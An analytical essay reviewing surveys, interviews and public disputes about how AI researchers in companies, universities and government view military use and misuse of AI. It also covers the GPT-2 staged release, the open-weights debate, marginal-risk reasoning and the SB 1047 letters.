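In 2019, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed professionals with AI skills at US-based AI companies about military work. According to CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship*, 164 people replied, a response rate of 1.4%. Of these, 38% felt positive about working on Pentagon projects, 39% were neutral and 24% felt negative. With so few replies, each figure has a margin of error of about seven points, which doesn't account for any differences between people who replied and those who didn't.

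CSET's survey also included an experiment, in which respondents were more comfortable working on humanitarian projects than on battlefield ones. The most convincing reason for refusing Pentagon-funded work, chosen by 59%, was that it might cause harm. The next most common was a lack of say over matters such as a project's goals and whether its results could be published. The biggest attraction of such work was the chance to do cutting-edge research on complex problems, as Catherine Aiken, one of the study's authors, explained in Axios' *AI talent appears open to working on defense* (2020).

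RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government, carried out a larger survey in 2021 and published the results in 2022 as *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence*. The survey covered software engineers and other technical staff in three groups: employees of large Silicon Valley companies, employees of defence contractors, and graduates of leading computer science departments who worked in the private sector. In total, 1,178 people replied, or 1.1% of those invited.

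Two Department of Defense offices paid for the study, according to *Exploring Civil-Military Views Regarding AI and Related Technologies*, the document the department filed to get the survey approved. In the recruitment plan, James Ryseff of RAND pointed to a rise in petitions, walkouts and other protests by technology workers, which had directly affected the department.

RAND described different ways in which the US military might use AI and asked how comfortable respondents were with each. The scenarios differed in how far they were from the battlefield, how much destruction they involved and how much control humans kept. CSET's comparison of the two surveys gives these results for RAND's respondents as a whole:

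| Scenario | Reaction |
|---|---|
| Auditing financial transactions | Overwhelmingly comfortable |
| Helping in natural disasters | Overwhelmingly comfortable |
| Improving battlefield supply chains | Overwhelmingly comfortable |
| Using force to intercept unmanned weapons | Overwhelmingly comfortable |
| AI recommends lethal force and a human decides | Significant concern |
| AI uses lethal force without supervision | 71% uncomfortable |

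The fourth row is the most informative. Respondents accepted force when the target was a machine and the purpose was protection, so violence as such did not bother them. The share uncomfortable with unsupervised killing is close to the 74% of Zhang's researchers who opposed work on autonomous weapons, but the comparison is rough because discomfort with a use is a weaker reaction than opposition to all research on it.

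The three groups held similar views of foreign threats. More than 66% of each considered cyberattacks a critical threat to the United States, and more than 75% considered Russia and China serious threats, ExecutiveGov reported. But almost 20% of engineers at defence contractors had served in the armed forces, compared with fewer than 2% of those in Silicon Valley. If contractors' engineers were more at ease with military AI, some would have acquired that attitude during military service, before joining their current employer.

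With response rates this low, non-response bias could be large. Suppose half of all engineers were comfortable with military AI, and 1.4% of them answered the survey but only 0.8% of the other half did, perhaps because some did not want to take part in a Pentagon-funded study. The overall response rate would be 1.1%, as in RAND's survey, but 64% of respondents would be comfortable. The bias could also run the other way, if people with strong objections were keener to reply.

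CSET points out that comparisons between the surveys are also limited because RAND asked whether people were comfortable with a use, while CSET asked whether they would work on it. A contractor's engineer may accept a use he would not want to work on himself, and a Silicon Valley engineer may join a project she dislikes because her manager asks her to.

Both surveys are now a poor guide to opinion at frontier labs, partly because engineers now face a different choice. In 2019, an engineer who opposed military work could often avoid it by staying off a particular project. By June 2026, a presidential memorandum was directing the Pentagon to adopt frontier models faster for soldiers and intelligence analysts, as Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe. Someone who improves a general model's reasoning may now be helping an army without joining a military project. Russia's full-scale invasion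 of Ukraine in 2022 may also have made some engineers more willing to help with defence, while the spread of cheap armed drones there may have put others off.

### American officials in 2026

A newer survey by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, asked national security specialists, rather than engineers, about some of the same uses. IST calls it the first unclassified survey of national security practitioners. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues invited 350 people between April and July 2026, and 111 completed the questionnaire. Of these, 87% were current or former members of the US government, with a median of ten years' service. The rest were academics, technologists and other specialists close to the field.

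Among those with government experience, 47% had served in the Defense Department, 36% in the State Department and 21% in the intelligence agencies. They included retired generals, diplomats and White House staff. Most knew AI through policy rather than through building or testing models. Of all respondents, 93% had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy in some way.

Survey respondents ranked misuse above loss of control as a threat to US national security. When they chose their top three AI threats, 72% included "adversarial misuse", with biological and cyber weapons as examples. Automated disinformation came second at 51%. The option closest to loss of control, humans gradually handing over decisions to AI, drew 39%. News coverage nevertheless emphasised loss of control. The headline of DiMolfetta's *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (2026) refers to the 87%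 of respondents who saw at least a 10% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years.

Those rankings don't show that officials worry more about misuse than other experts do. In the MIT panel's survey, only 26.8% put weapons and cyberattacks among their three greatest worries, but they chose from 24 risks of every kind, including discrimination and lost jobs. IST asked only about threats to national security, where weapons are bound to rank high. The word "adversarial" also limits misuse to adversaries, so an official who feared misuse by her own government would have had to express that elsewhere.

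She could have done so in the questions on red lines, where respondents chose which limits on AI they would propose to prevent escalation or large-scale harm.

| Proposed limit | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons | 96% |
| AI must not control nuclear command systems on its own | 89% |
| AI must not start military action that could escalate between states | 70% |
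| No autonomous cyber operations | 67% |
| No autonomous lethal force without human authorisation | 56% |
| No AI in mass surveillance | 52% |

Among officials, 56% wanted a limit on autonomous weapons, while 74% of machine learning researchers opposed work on them in 2019. The gap is in the expected direction, but it doesn't establish that officials are more relaxed, because the researchers judged whether anyone should develop the weapons and the officials judged whether to propose a formal limit on their use. An official who didn't choose a limit may like such weapons, or may think a ban would be impossible to enforce. On surveillance, officials were the more restrictive group, with 52% wanting a limit and 41% of researchers opposed to the work, though the officials were asked about "mass surveillance", which sounds worse than the "surveillance technologies" researchers were asked about.

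The officials also disagreed with one another, though a survey that divides respondents by sector would count them all as "government". One wanted the United States to support a ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people, and compared their spread to that of biological weapons. Another complained that leaders had held back innovation by focusing too much on risk.

IST recruited through professional contacts and then through respondents' referrals, and it offered $150 for taking part. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that this may have attracted people who already considered AI an important policy issue. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey, had published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it could be done safely. Officials who shared its concerns may have been more willing to spend 30 to 50 minutes on the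 questions.

### Institutions and their staff

An institution's policy is a poor guide to the views of the people who work there. In its AI strategy of January 2026, the Pentagon said that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment". That September, a senior Pentagon official publicly rejected growing fears about AI, according to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026). Yet IST's respondents, nearly half of whom had worked at the Defense Department, leaned towards caution when they weighed speed against safety. People filling in a confidential questionnaire don't answer to a president as officials who set policy do.

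The same caution applies to the bodies that test AI for governments. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the government said the institute would focus on serious security risks, including the use of AI to help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It told the centre to test for risks in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to look for hidden malicious behaviour in foreign AI systems.

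Both remits give a prominent place to malicious use, mainly by criminals or hostile states. But staff at the two institutes did not change their opinions when the institutes were renamed. A chemist at the British institute may test whether models help with nerve agents because that is her job, but worry more about unemployment. Her published work would look the same as that of a colleague who applied because he feared chemical attacks.

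The main task of the American nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, is to keep the country's nuclear arsenal safe and reliable. They also help stop other countries and terrorists from getting nuclear weapons. Researchers who work on the arsenal have presumably accepted that some weapons research is legitimate, so they might be less inclined than academics to consider military AI a misuse. They might also be stricter about who gets access to dangerous knowledge, since secrecy is part of their daily work.

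In an essay published by CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, a former chief risk officer at the National Security Agency wrote that people inside the agency saw its work differently from how technology executives and engineers did. The official said this divide took time to develop and to heal. This is one senior official's recollection, and it concerns trust in an intelligence agency more than AI.

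Surveys provide almost no evidence of what AI researchers in government think about misuse. The UCL team grouped government researchers with company staff, Pew had too few to report, and Zhang and colleagues compared only universities and companies. About 13 of IST's respondents had worked at the Energy Department, which includes the weapons laboratories, and about nine at the Commerce Department, which includes the American AI centre. Some were probably policy officials, and some had probably left those departments. Even if all 13 from the Energy Department were current AI researchers and seven of them called misuse their greatest worry, the true share among their colleagues could be from about 25% to 81%.

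## Interviews with researchers at companies and universities

Interviewers can ask researchers to explain differences between employers that surveys only measure. For example, a 2019 survey found that company researchers opposed work on surveillance tools more strongly than university researchers did, but the ratings don't show why. Interviews can also show what researchers feel able to say at work. This matters because colleagues can't distinguish a researcher who keeps her worries private from one who has none.

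However, 25 long interviews can't establish how common a view is. People also don't always know why they believe something. A lab employee may sincerely think that evidence led her to an opinion she picked up from colleagues.

### Interviews about automated AI research

The most direct comparison of frontier labs and universities was about automated AI research, not misuse. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked about AI systems that could help build frontier models. They also asked about an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AI builds a better one, faster than the last, until the process no longer needs people. The interviews bear on misuse only indirectly, by showing how people in each sector discuss severe risks.

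The team invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier labs, which the study defined as xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and four had left such labs. Nine were academics: three professors, a postdoctoral fellow and five PhD students. The remaining five worked at large technology companies, a startup and non-profits.

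Interviewers asked participants whether their colleagues regularly talked about automated AI research, and whether those colleagues were worried or excited. Every participant at a frontier lab reported regular discussions. One lab researcher was impressed that leaders brought up the dangers themselves and encouraged staff to think about them. Another said that even colleagues who did not believe in AGI had these conversations at work.

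Academics described a different atmosphere. One PhD student doubted that most AI researchers thought about the problem at all. Another said that people who raised such ideas in academic circles risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", although people discussed them freely in Silicon Valley. A professor said scepticism was part of academic culture, where people take a lack of criticism as a sign of ignorance. Field and colleagues link this attitude to decades of unfulfilled promises about AI and to peer review, which rewards finding fault.

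The two groups' views still overlapped. Twenty of the 25 participants named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, so at least four of the nine academics did. Sixteen expressed some scepticism about explosive growth. At least two of them were current or former lab researchers, because the academics and the five people from other organisations total only 14. One professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, while one lab researcher expected change to be gradual.

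Interviewees mainly discussed misuse as a risk that faster progress would worsen. Participants in 18 interviews said automated research would amplify other risks from AI. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) gives chemical, biological and cyber harms as examples, but these are Field's own, and the interviewees may have had other dangers in mind.

Two other themes suggest different misusers. In six interviews, participants expected labs to restrict access to their best models to stop the capabilities from spreading, and Field and colleagues suggest that distrust of other users may be one reason. Participants in six interviews also worried about the concentration of power. A former lab researcher feared that the first organisation to automate AI research would gain permanent control over AI's future. In that case, the misuser could be a government or the lab itself, and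 keeping the model private would not prevent the misuse.

### What each side said about the other

Participants also tried to explain why researchers at labs and universities saw misuse risk so differently, sometimes by describing their own workplace and sometimes by describing people elsewhere.

| Explanation | Who gave it | Whom it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders encourage talk about severe risks | Current lab researchers | Their own labs |
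| Seeing rapid progress at first hand makes it easier to believe in more | A former lab researcher | Lab staff |
| Believers leave universities for labs | Lab participants | Lab staff |
| Talk of an intelligence explosion damages a reputation | A PhD student | Academics |
| Academic culture rewards scepticism | A professor | Academics |
| Academics fear losing funding if they raise the subject | A current lab researcher | Academics |
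| Academics know less about the subject than many politicians do | A current lab researcher | Academics |
| Labs exaggerate to please investors | Sceptical participants | Labs |

What people say about their own workplace deserves more weight, especially when it is unflattering. The PhD student had little to gain by describing academics as quick to mock. The lab researchers' praise for their leaders is weaker evidence, because it also makes their own decision to stay look good. Still, the team anonymised the interviews, so praising their leaders would not have helped the researchers get promoted.

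A lab researcher made the claim about funding, and none of the academics Field and colleagues quote said the same. The researcher may have been remembering an earlier university job or repeating what lab staff say about universities. A better test would be to ask professors whether they had left a risk out of a grant application, and why.

Field and colleagues attribute the claim about exaggeration to "more skeptical participants" without saying where those participants worked. A startup founder described a similar pressure, saying that labs had to raise billions of dollars and manage investors' expectations. He was explaining why labs would release their best models instead of hiding them, and did not accuse anyone of inventing dangers.

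A company's incentive to exaggerate misuse risk is less clear. Saying that a model could help a terrorist make a virus advertises the model's power, but it also invites regulation and may frighten away customers. A professor therefore can't tell from the company's incentives alone whether it is overstating or understating the danger.

The findings about what people can discuss may not apply to misuse either. A professor who studies cloned voices can point to victims and court cases, so colleagues are unlikely to call her a crackpot. At a lab, talking about a machine that might one day improve itself carries little risk. An employee who objects to what a paying customer is doing with the current model threatens this year's revenue, so managers who encourage talk of self-improving machines could still discourage such objections.

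### How reliable the comparison is

Field and colleagues used a non-random sample. They found seven participants by searching for papers with terms such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", and eight through workshops at machine-learning conferences. The other ten came through referrals and professional contacts from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that also funded the study.

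Both groups may therefore be unusual. Academics who publish on self-improving AI probably take it more seriously than most professors do, so the study may understate the difference between the sectors. But lab researchers who know people in AI safety may be more worried than their colleagues, which would make the difference look too large. The team looked for people who disagreed with one another, which helps show the range of views but not how many people hold each one.

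Field sorted the interviews into themes by himself, so nobody can measure how often a second reader would have disagreed with him.

The team also used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to classify participants' positions for the charts that compare views by type of employer. Claude received one anonymised transcript at a time and could answer that a participant had no clear position. In the team's published example prompt, Claude also had to supply supporting quotations.

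But Claude's prompt also included the kind of organisation the participant worked for. Suppose a researcher says that AI will probably automate most research, though some hard problems remain. A classifier biased towards reading lab researchers as optimistic might put her in the "clear path" group if she works at a lab, and in the "major obstacles" group if she works at a university. The chart would then show a difference between sectors that was absent from the researchers' answers. Removing the employer from the prompt would have avoided this risk.

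Some of the paper's totals don't match. According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable systems for internal use. In the results section, the figure is half of the 20 who clearly addressed the question, or ten people. Adding the six with mixed views gives only 16. The quotations are therefore more useful than the counts, though they can only show which reasons exist in a sector, not how common those reasons are.

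### Engineers and the uses of their software

For *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source* (2022), Widder, Nafus and colleagues interviewed contributors to an open-source project for making deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos of people. The contributors tended to hold users responsible for harmful use, appealing to "Freedom 0", the free software principle that anyone may run a program for any purpose. Many also thought that technology was neutral and that deepfakes were inevitable.

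These beliefs and the decision to publish the code both limited what the contributors thought they could do, since a developer can't take a published program back from one abuser. Widder and colleagues distinguish harm caused by how software is built from harm caused by how people use it. Openness helps with the first kind because anyone can read the code and report a problem, such as a program that secretly uploads users' photographs. But being able to read the code doesn't let anyone stop a person from using a working program to make fake pornography of a former girlfriend.

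The argument from inevitability is a claim about marginal risk. If a dozen similar deepfake programs exist, closing one may prevent very little harm, because its users will switch to another. But all 12 developers can make the same argument, and together their programs make deepfakes much easier to produce. The argument is also weaker for the first or best program of its kind, whose users have no equally good alternative.

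Engineers elsewhere also tended to see harmful use as somebody else's responsibility. Widder and Nafus (2023) interviewed 27 AI engineers in industry, open source and academia for *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"*. They found that engineers often did not think they had the power, ability or duty to answer the questions in responsible AI guidelines, partly because developers build AI products from components made by other people.

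For example, a university group might publish a program that finds faces in photographs. A company might then add it to a video system that police use to identify people at a protest. The academics can say they only released a general method, the company can say its customer chose the target, and the police can say they bought a lawful product. All three could be honest and concerned about surveillance, and still conclude that someone else should have prevented this use.

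Widder and Nafus found this reasoning in a group that included people from companies and universities, so it can't be purely a product of commercial pressure. The way people build software also encourages it. But they interviewed only 27 engineers, so their study can't show whether the reasoning is equally common in each sector.

For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 people and interviewed 21 about ethical concerns in software work, including military uses, surveillance, privacy and advertising. The concerns ranged from a single bug to whether an entire industry should exist. Unlike the deepfake developers, participants often blamed their employers' decisions more than they blamed individual users.

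Many participants in the study by Widder and colleagues had identified a problem but could not fix it. The study attributes this to organisational incentives and to participants' own insecurity. For instance, an engineer who depends on her job for a visa takes a much greater risk by objecting than a colleague who could find another job within a week. If she stayed silent, her immigration status would probably be a bigger reason than a lack of concern. Widder and colleagues conclude that engineers need collective power to act on ethical problems, as well as training to notice them.

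The participants in *It's about power* were software engineers in general, so the study provides little evidence about AI researchers. All three studies also came out by 2023. A frontier lab today can block users of a model it runs on its own servers, an option the deepfake developers lacked.

### Staff whose job is ethics

Some companies employ people to raise concerns that engineers find hard to raise. Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) call them "ethics owners" in *Owning Ethics*, which draws on interviews with such staff in Silicon Valley. The companies made them responsible for ethics but expected them to work within the industry's usual assumptions, including that technical fixes could solve social problems and that the market set the limits of what a company could do. Under the second assumption, an ethics owner might win support for a filter that blocks abusive requests but not for turning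 down a profitable customer.

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) studied technology workers whose job was to bring AI ethics into product development. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* describes three obstacles these workers faced. Companies put product launches first. They rewarded measurable results, and ethics was hard to measure. Companies also reorganised teams so often that ethics staff lost the contacts and knowledge they relied on.

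Launch deadlines, the difficulty of measuring prevented harm, and staff moving between teams all make it harder to prevent misuse. Suppose a product manager wants to release a voice-cloning tool on Monday, and an ethics specialist asks for two more weeks to add a check that the speaker has agreed. The manager can say exactly what the delay will cost, but the specialist can't count the pensioners the check would protect from fraud, because nobody sees the frauds it prevents. By the time evidence of abuse arrives, the manager who promised to fix the problem may be on another team.

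Ali and colleagues also found that ethics workers took personal risks when they raised problems, and that these risks were greater for people from marginalised backgrounds. Even ethics workers may therefore keep some worries to themselves.

### A survey about silence in meetings

In October 2026, the technology site Tech.co reported that 82% of AI workers had stayed silent about safety in internal meetings. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) attributes the figure to a study by Movchan Agency, a British public relations firm. The headline mentions only safety, but the firm asked people whether they had kept quiet about a concern over safety, capability or accuracy because speaking felt professionally risky. Someone who kept quiet for that reason about a chatbot getting dates wrong would count towards the 82%, even if she had never thought about misuse.

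More than half (54%) said this had happened more than once. Asked why, 42% cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry, and 40% cited fear of losing their shares in the company. These reasons resemble the insecurity that Widder, Zhen and colleagues described, but they don't show how often staff stay quiet. If every worker had 20 independent occasions to raise a concern and spoke up 92% of the time, about 81% would have stayed silent at least once, and 48% more than once. A workplace where people nearly always speak up could therefore produce figures close to Movchan's.

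The source is another reason for caution. Nearly three months before the Tech.co article, journalists reported that Movchan Agency was sending story ideas to reporters under the names of invented publicists. Its founder confirmed that 15 of the names were fabricated (PRSA, *PR Firm Used AI-Generated Publicists to Pitch Journalists*, 2026). She said the practice was a temporary response to a problem with the agency's email, but a freelance journalist had found such messages from 2025 (Tech.eu, *When AI starts pretending to be your PR team, it's a problem*, 2026).

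The agency had a record of deceiving journalists and an interest in the survey's results. It sells advice on public communication, and many respondents reportedly said they would leave for a company with a more honest public position. This does not prove that anyone invented the respondents, but unless someone can check who answered and how the agency found them, the 82% should not count as evidence about frontier labs, let alone about differences between sectors.

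Other reports of unease inside labs come from better sources but have similar selection problems. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, March 2024) covered a report commissioned by the US government that described significant safety concerns among staff at leading AI companies. People with such concerns had more reason than their contented colleagues to talk to the report's writers.

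AIWI, a non-profit that works to protect AI employees who raise concerns, has opened an anonymous survey approved by an ethics board at Coventry University. Respondents don't have to name their company, which may reassure frightened employees but makes it harder to compare labs or confirm that an answer came from a lab.

### Reasons that recur

Fear for one's career appears in accounts of both sectors, though people stand to lose different things. Company engineers and ethics staff described pressure from managers, launch dates and the need to keep a job, while academics described the judgement of their peers. A tenured professor is much harder to dismiss than an engineer, so she might be freer to criticise a company's customers. A PhD student who hopes to work for that company is less free to do so, and five of the nine academics Field and colleagues interviewed were PhD students.

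Whom people hold responsible for misuse varies more with their place in the chain between research and use than with their employer or sector. The deepfake developers pointed to users, AI engineers to the people before or after them in the chain, and many software engineers to their employers. A university researcher who publishes code may reason more like an open-source volunteer than like a professor at the same university who advises a police force.

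The interviews barely compare how company staff and academics deal with concerns about how their own work is used. Researchers studying companies have asked what happens when staff object to a product or a customer, while Field and colleagues asked academics about a hypothetical future technology. It would be fairer to ask professors whether they have ever kept quiet about what a funder or research partner was doing with their work.

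## Disputes over publishing results and releasing model weights

Decisions about what to release may be better evidence of concern over misuse than survey answers, because a laboratory that withholds a result can lose citations, users and goodwill, and researchers give up nothing by ticking "very worried". However, managers usually make these decisions, and their staff may disagree with them.

### GPT-2

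In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several plausible paragraphs from a short prompt. It released a small version with 124 million parameters but held back the full 1.5-billion-parameter model because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It then released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November.

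Between stages, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse and shared the model with outside researchers. A Cornell University team found that readers rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10 on average, barely above the 6.72 for the August version. By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Several university researchers objected to OpenAI's delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model. Anima Anandkumar, who worked at both Caltech and Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and making the work harder to reproduce. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University thought the model was a modest advance and criticised how OpenAI had presented it to the press. Hugh Zhang, then at Stanford, argued that others could build the same model anyway, and that people would learn to be wary of machine-written text as they had of edited photographs.

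Zhang's prediction about copying soon came true. In August 2019, Vanya Cohen and Aaron Gokaslan of Brown University released a model the same size as OpenAI's GPT-2, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. But Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, decided not to release his imitation after talking to OpenAI and others. All three were at universities and had no product to protect, yet they made opposite choices about release.

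When OpenAI kept GPT-2 private in February 2019, it had no language model on sale, and it didn't begin selling access to one until 2020. The decision therefore protected no existing revenue, although the announcement attracted a lot of attention. Virologists had already argued over withholding dangerous methods, but AI researchers had few procedures for doing so. In autumn 2019, most respondents to Zhang and Anderljung's survey favoured some form of review before publication.

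### What language researchers do about misuse

Three years later, in *Thorny Roses*, Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023) asked people who work on language technology how they dealt with such risks. They advertised an anonymous survey on Twitter, Reddit and mailing lists from April to June 2022. Of the 256 people who took part, only 48 finished it, and 62.5% of those worked in academia. Nearly all were in Europe or North America.

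The team defined dual use as the malicious reuse of research products developed without harmful intent. This definition is narrower than the usual one and excludes tools whose main purpose is harmful.

Most respondents (77%) said the potential misuse of their research was somewhat or very important to them, but only 46% thought about it often or always. When asked what they did to limit misuse, 31.8% said they did nothing, the most common answer. Another 22.7% tried to choose tasks that seemed hard to misuse. Others described the risks in their papers or limited access to their code and data, which can also keep out legitimate users.

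Kaffee and colleagues asked respondents how well their institutions supported them in preventing misuse, and only 37.5% felt positive about that support. The team concluded that publishers, universities and companies should all do more, and that until they do, the responsibility lies with individual researchers. Respondents may not share this view, because the team did not ask them who should prevent misuse.

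The team proposed a checklist of eight questions for researchers to answer in their papers:

1. Have they stated the intended use of what they created?
2. Could companies or governments use it for surveillance?
3. Could it have military uses?
4. Could someone use it to harm or oppress people, especially marginalised groups?
5. Could someone use it to manipulate people, for example through disinformation?
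6. Did they use their institution's resources, or others, to limit misuse?
7. Did their institution give them ethics training that covered misuse?
8. Did its ethics board review and approve the work for dual use?

Many academics would find it hard to answer yes to the last question, because university ethics boards typically check how a study treats its participants and seldom consider what other people might do with the results.

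Kaffee and colleagues do not compare sectors, and their sample of 30 academics and 18 others was too small to support much of a comparison. On a question that split respondents evenly, the survey could reliably detect only a gap of about 42 percentage points or more between the two groups. People interested in misuse were also more likely to finish the survey.

### The arguments over open weights

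Critics of OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 mostly wanted that one model released. The later dispute is over whether developers should release the weights of powerful models at all, and whether governments should stop them.

Frontier labs that sell access to their models stress control over how the models are used. They can refuse requests, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts, but only when the models run on their own servers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar point in July 2026 and called for mandatory safety testing of both open and closed models before release, as ChinaTechNews reported in *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026).

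Even so, Amodei (2026) called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" in *Our position on open-weights models* and denied ever advocating a ban. His main worry was that authoritarian governments would build AI more powerful than America's and use it for conquest or repression. He pointed out that this danger is the same whether or not those governments publish the weights.

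Companies that favour open weights stress access and independence. On 24 July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others published a letter defending open-weight AI (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). The signatories argued that downloadable models widen access and give users more control, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits*. On safety, they argued that open models can strengthen cybersecurity, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*. For instance, a hospital's security team can run such a model on its own machines without sending details of the hospital's weak points to an outside company.

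OpenAI and Google signed within days, after their absence had become the main story (Masnick, 2026). *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic was then the only major lab that had not signed, although it had made a similar case in June, when the US government pulled its Fable 5 model. By 3 August, more than 270 organisations had signed.

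University researchers often need access to a model's weights. To study why a model refuses some requests and answers others, they have to examine its internals, which a chat window does not allow. A company may also change or retire a model it hosts, and then nobody can repeat experiments on the old version. Academics who argue for releasing weights for these reasons usually accept that criminals will use open models, but they ask for evidence that the release makes misuse worse.

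Governments have taken different positions on open weights. In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, found too little evidence to justify restricting them and advised the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act. Two years later, some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, a proposal that had as much to do with rivalry with China as with criminal misuse.

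### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the harm it makes possible beyond what existing tools already allow. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, many of them university researchers, proposed six steps for assessing it. The steps can be applied to phishing, for example, in which a criminal sends messages that trick people into handing over money or passwords.

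1. Define the threat. A gang emails 100,000 payroll clerks each month, posing as employees who want their salaries paid into a new account.
2. Estimate the risk without the release. With templates, hired writers and chatbots that it misleads about its purpose, the gang already fools 100 clerks a month.
3. Count the existing defences. Spam filters block most of the messages, and many firms telephone an employee before changing bank details. The figure of 100 already takes these into account.
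4. Estimate what the release adds. With an open-weight model on its own computer, the gang writes better messages and fools 106 clerks. The marginal risk is six victims a month, even though the model wrote the messages that fooled all 106.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition. If more firms made the telephone call, the extra six might escape.
6. State the assumptions. The estimate would be too high if the gang could not launder any more money than it already does, however many clerks it fooled.

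Kapoor and colleagues found that existing research on phishing, bioweapons and other kinds of misuse was too incomplete to establish the marginal risk of open models, though this doesn't mean the risk is small. A study showing only that an open model can write a phishing email, for example, leaves out most of the steps needed to establish marginal risk.

Critics of open release reply that small margins add up, as they could with the deepfake programs. If each of ten successive releases raises the number of victims by 6%, the total goes from 100 to 179. The margin may also grow as models improve. A stronger model could answer the clerk's questions and imitate the employee's voice when the firm telephones, which would defeat the defence in the third step. If closed models refused to do this and an open one did not, its release might double the number of victims.

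Developers can test for such dangers before release, as OpenAI did with the open-weight models it published in August 2025. Its researchers trained one of them to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with models already available. They concluded that it might add slightly to what other open models could do in biology, but did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI thus justified releasing the weights with the same argument the academics had used.

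The margin also depends on how soon someone else will release an equally good model. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivalled those of Anthropic and OpenAI. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka put the best open-weight model about three months behind the best public closed ones. In October, the research group Epoch AI had estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

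In the phishing example, releasing a model three months before an equivalent one would add 18 victims in total. That makes withholding look less worthwhile, unless defenders can use the time. A bank that needs four months to introduce better checks would benefit much more from a six-month delay than from a three-month one.

### The letters on California's SB 1047

In 2024, researchers and companies publicly took sides over SB 1047, a California bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans against disasters such as mass-casualty weapons and major cyberattacks, and let the state sue them if they failed to take reasonable care and serious harm followed. Developers could also have remained responsible for versions of their models that others had modified cheaply, which alarmed supporters of open weights. The legislature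 passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

These disputes did not split neatly between university scientists and company staff, so views on misuse did not simply follow the employer.

| Who | Where they worked | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | University of Montreal | For |
| Stuart Russell | University of California, Berkeley | For |
| Geoffrey Hinton | University of Toronto, formerly Google | For |
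| More than 100 current and former lab employees | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI | For |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | Benefits probably outweighed costs, after amendments |
| Fei-Fei Li | Stanford and the start-up World Labs | Against |
| Yann LeCun | Meta and New York University | Against |
| Jason Kwon | OpenAI | Against |

Faculty and students at the University of California also signed a letter against the bill, so Russell's own university was divided. These examples show that working for a university or a company does not determine a person's view of the bill. But most of these people are famous or chose to speak, so we can't estimate from their positions what share of professors or engineers supported it.

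A company's business model did not determine its position on the state bill either. OpenAI and Anthropic both sold access to closed models, but OpenAI's Kwon wanted the federal government to set the rules, while Anthropic's Amodei cautiously favoured the amended bill. Meta, which released its models' weights, opposed the bill, as did Google.

The employees' letter, published in September, is the most useful evidence here because many of the signatories disagreed with their employers. The signatories warned that the strongest models could soon give more people access to biological weapons and make it easier to attack critical infrastructure. But some had already left their companies, perhaps because of such worries, and the hundred or so who signed were a tiny fraction of the staff at five large employers.

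Opponents of the bill were not necessarily less worried about misuse. Li argued that the bill would punish original developers for what others did with their models and deprive universities of open models to study. Her position was also hard to classify, because the investors in her start-up included Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that campaigned against the bill.

### The cryptographic findings of 2026

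On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, but they restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also strengthened the safeguards that stop their models from helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography.

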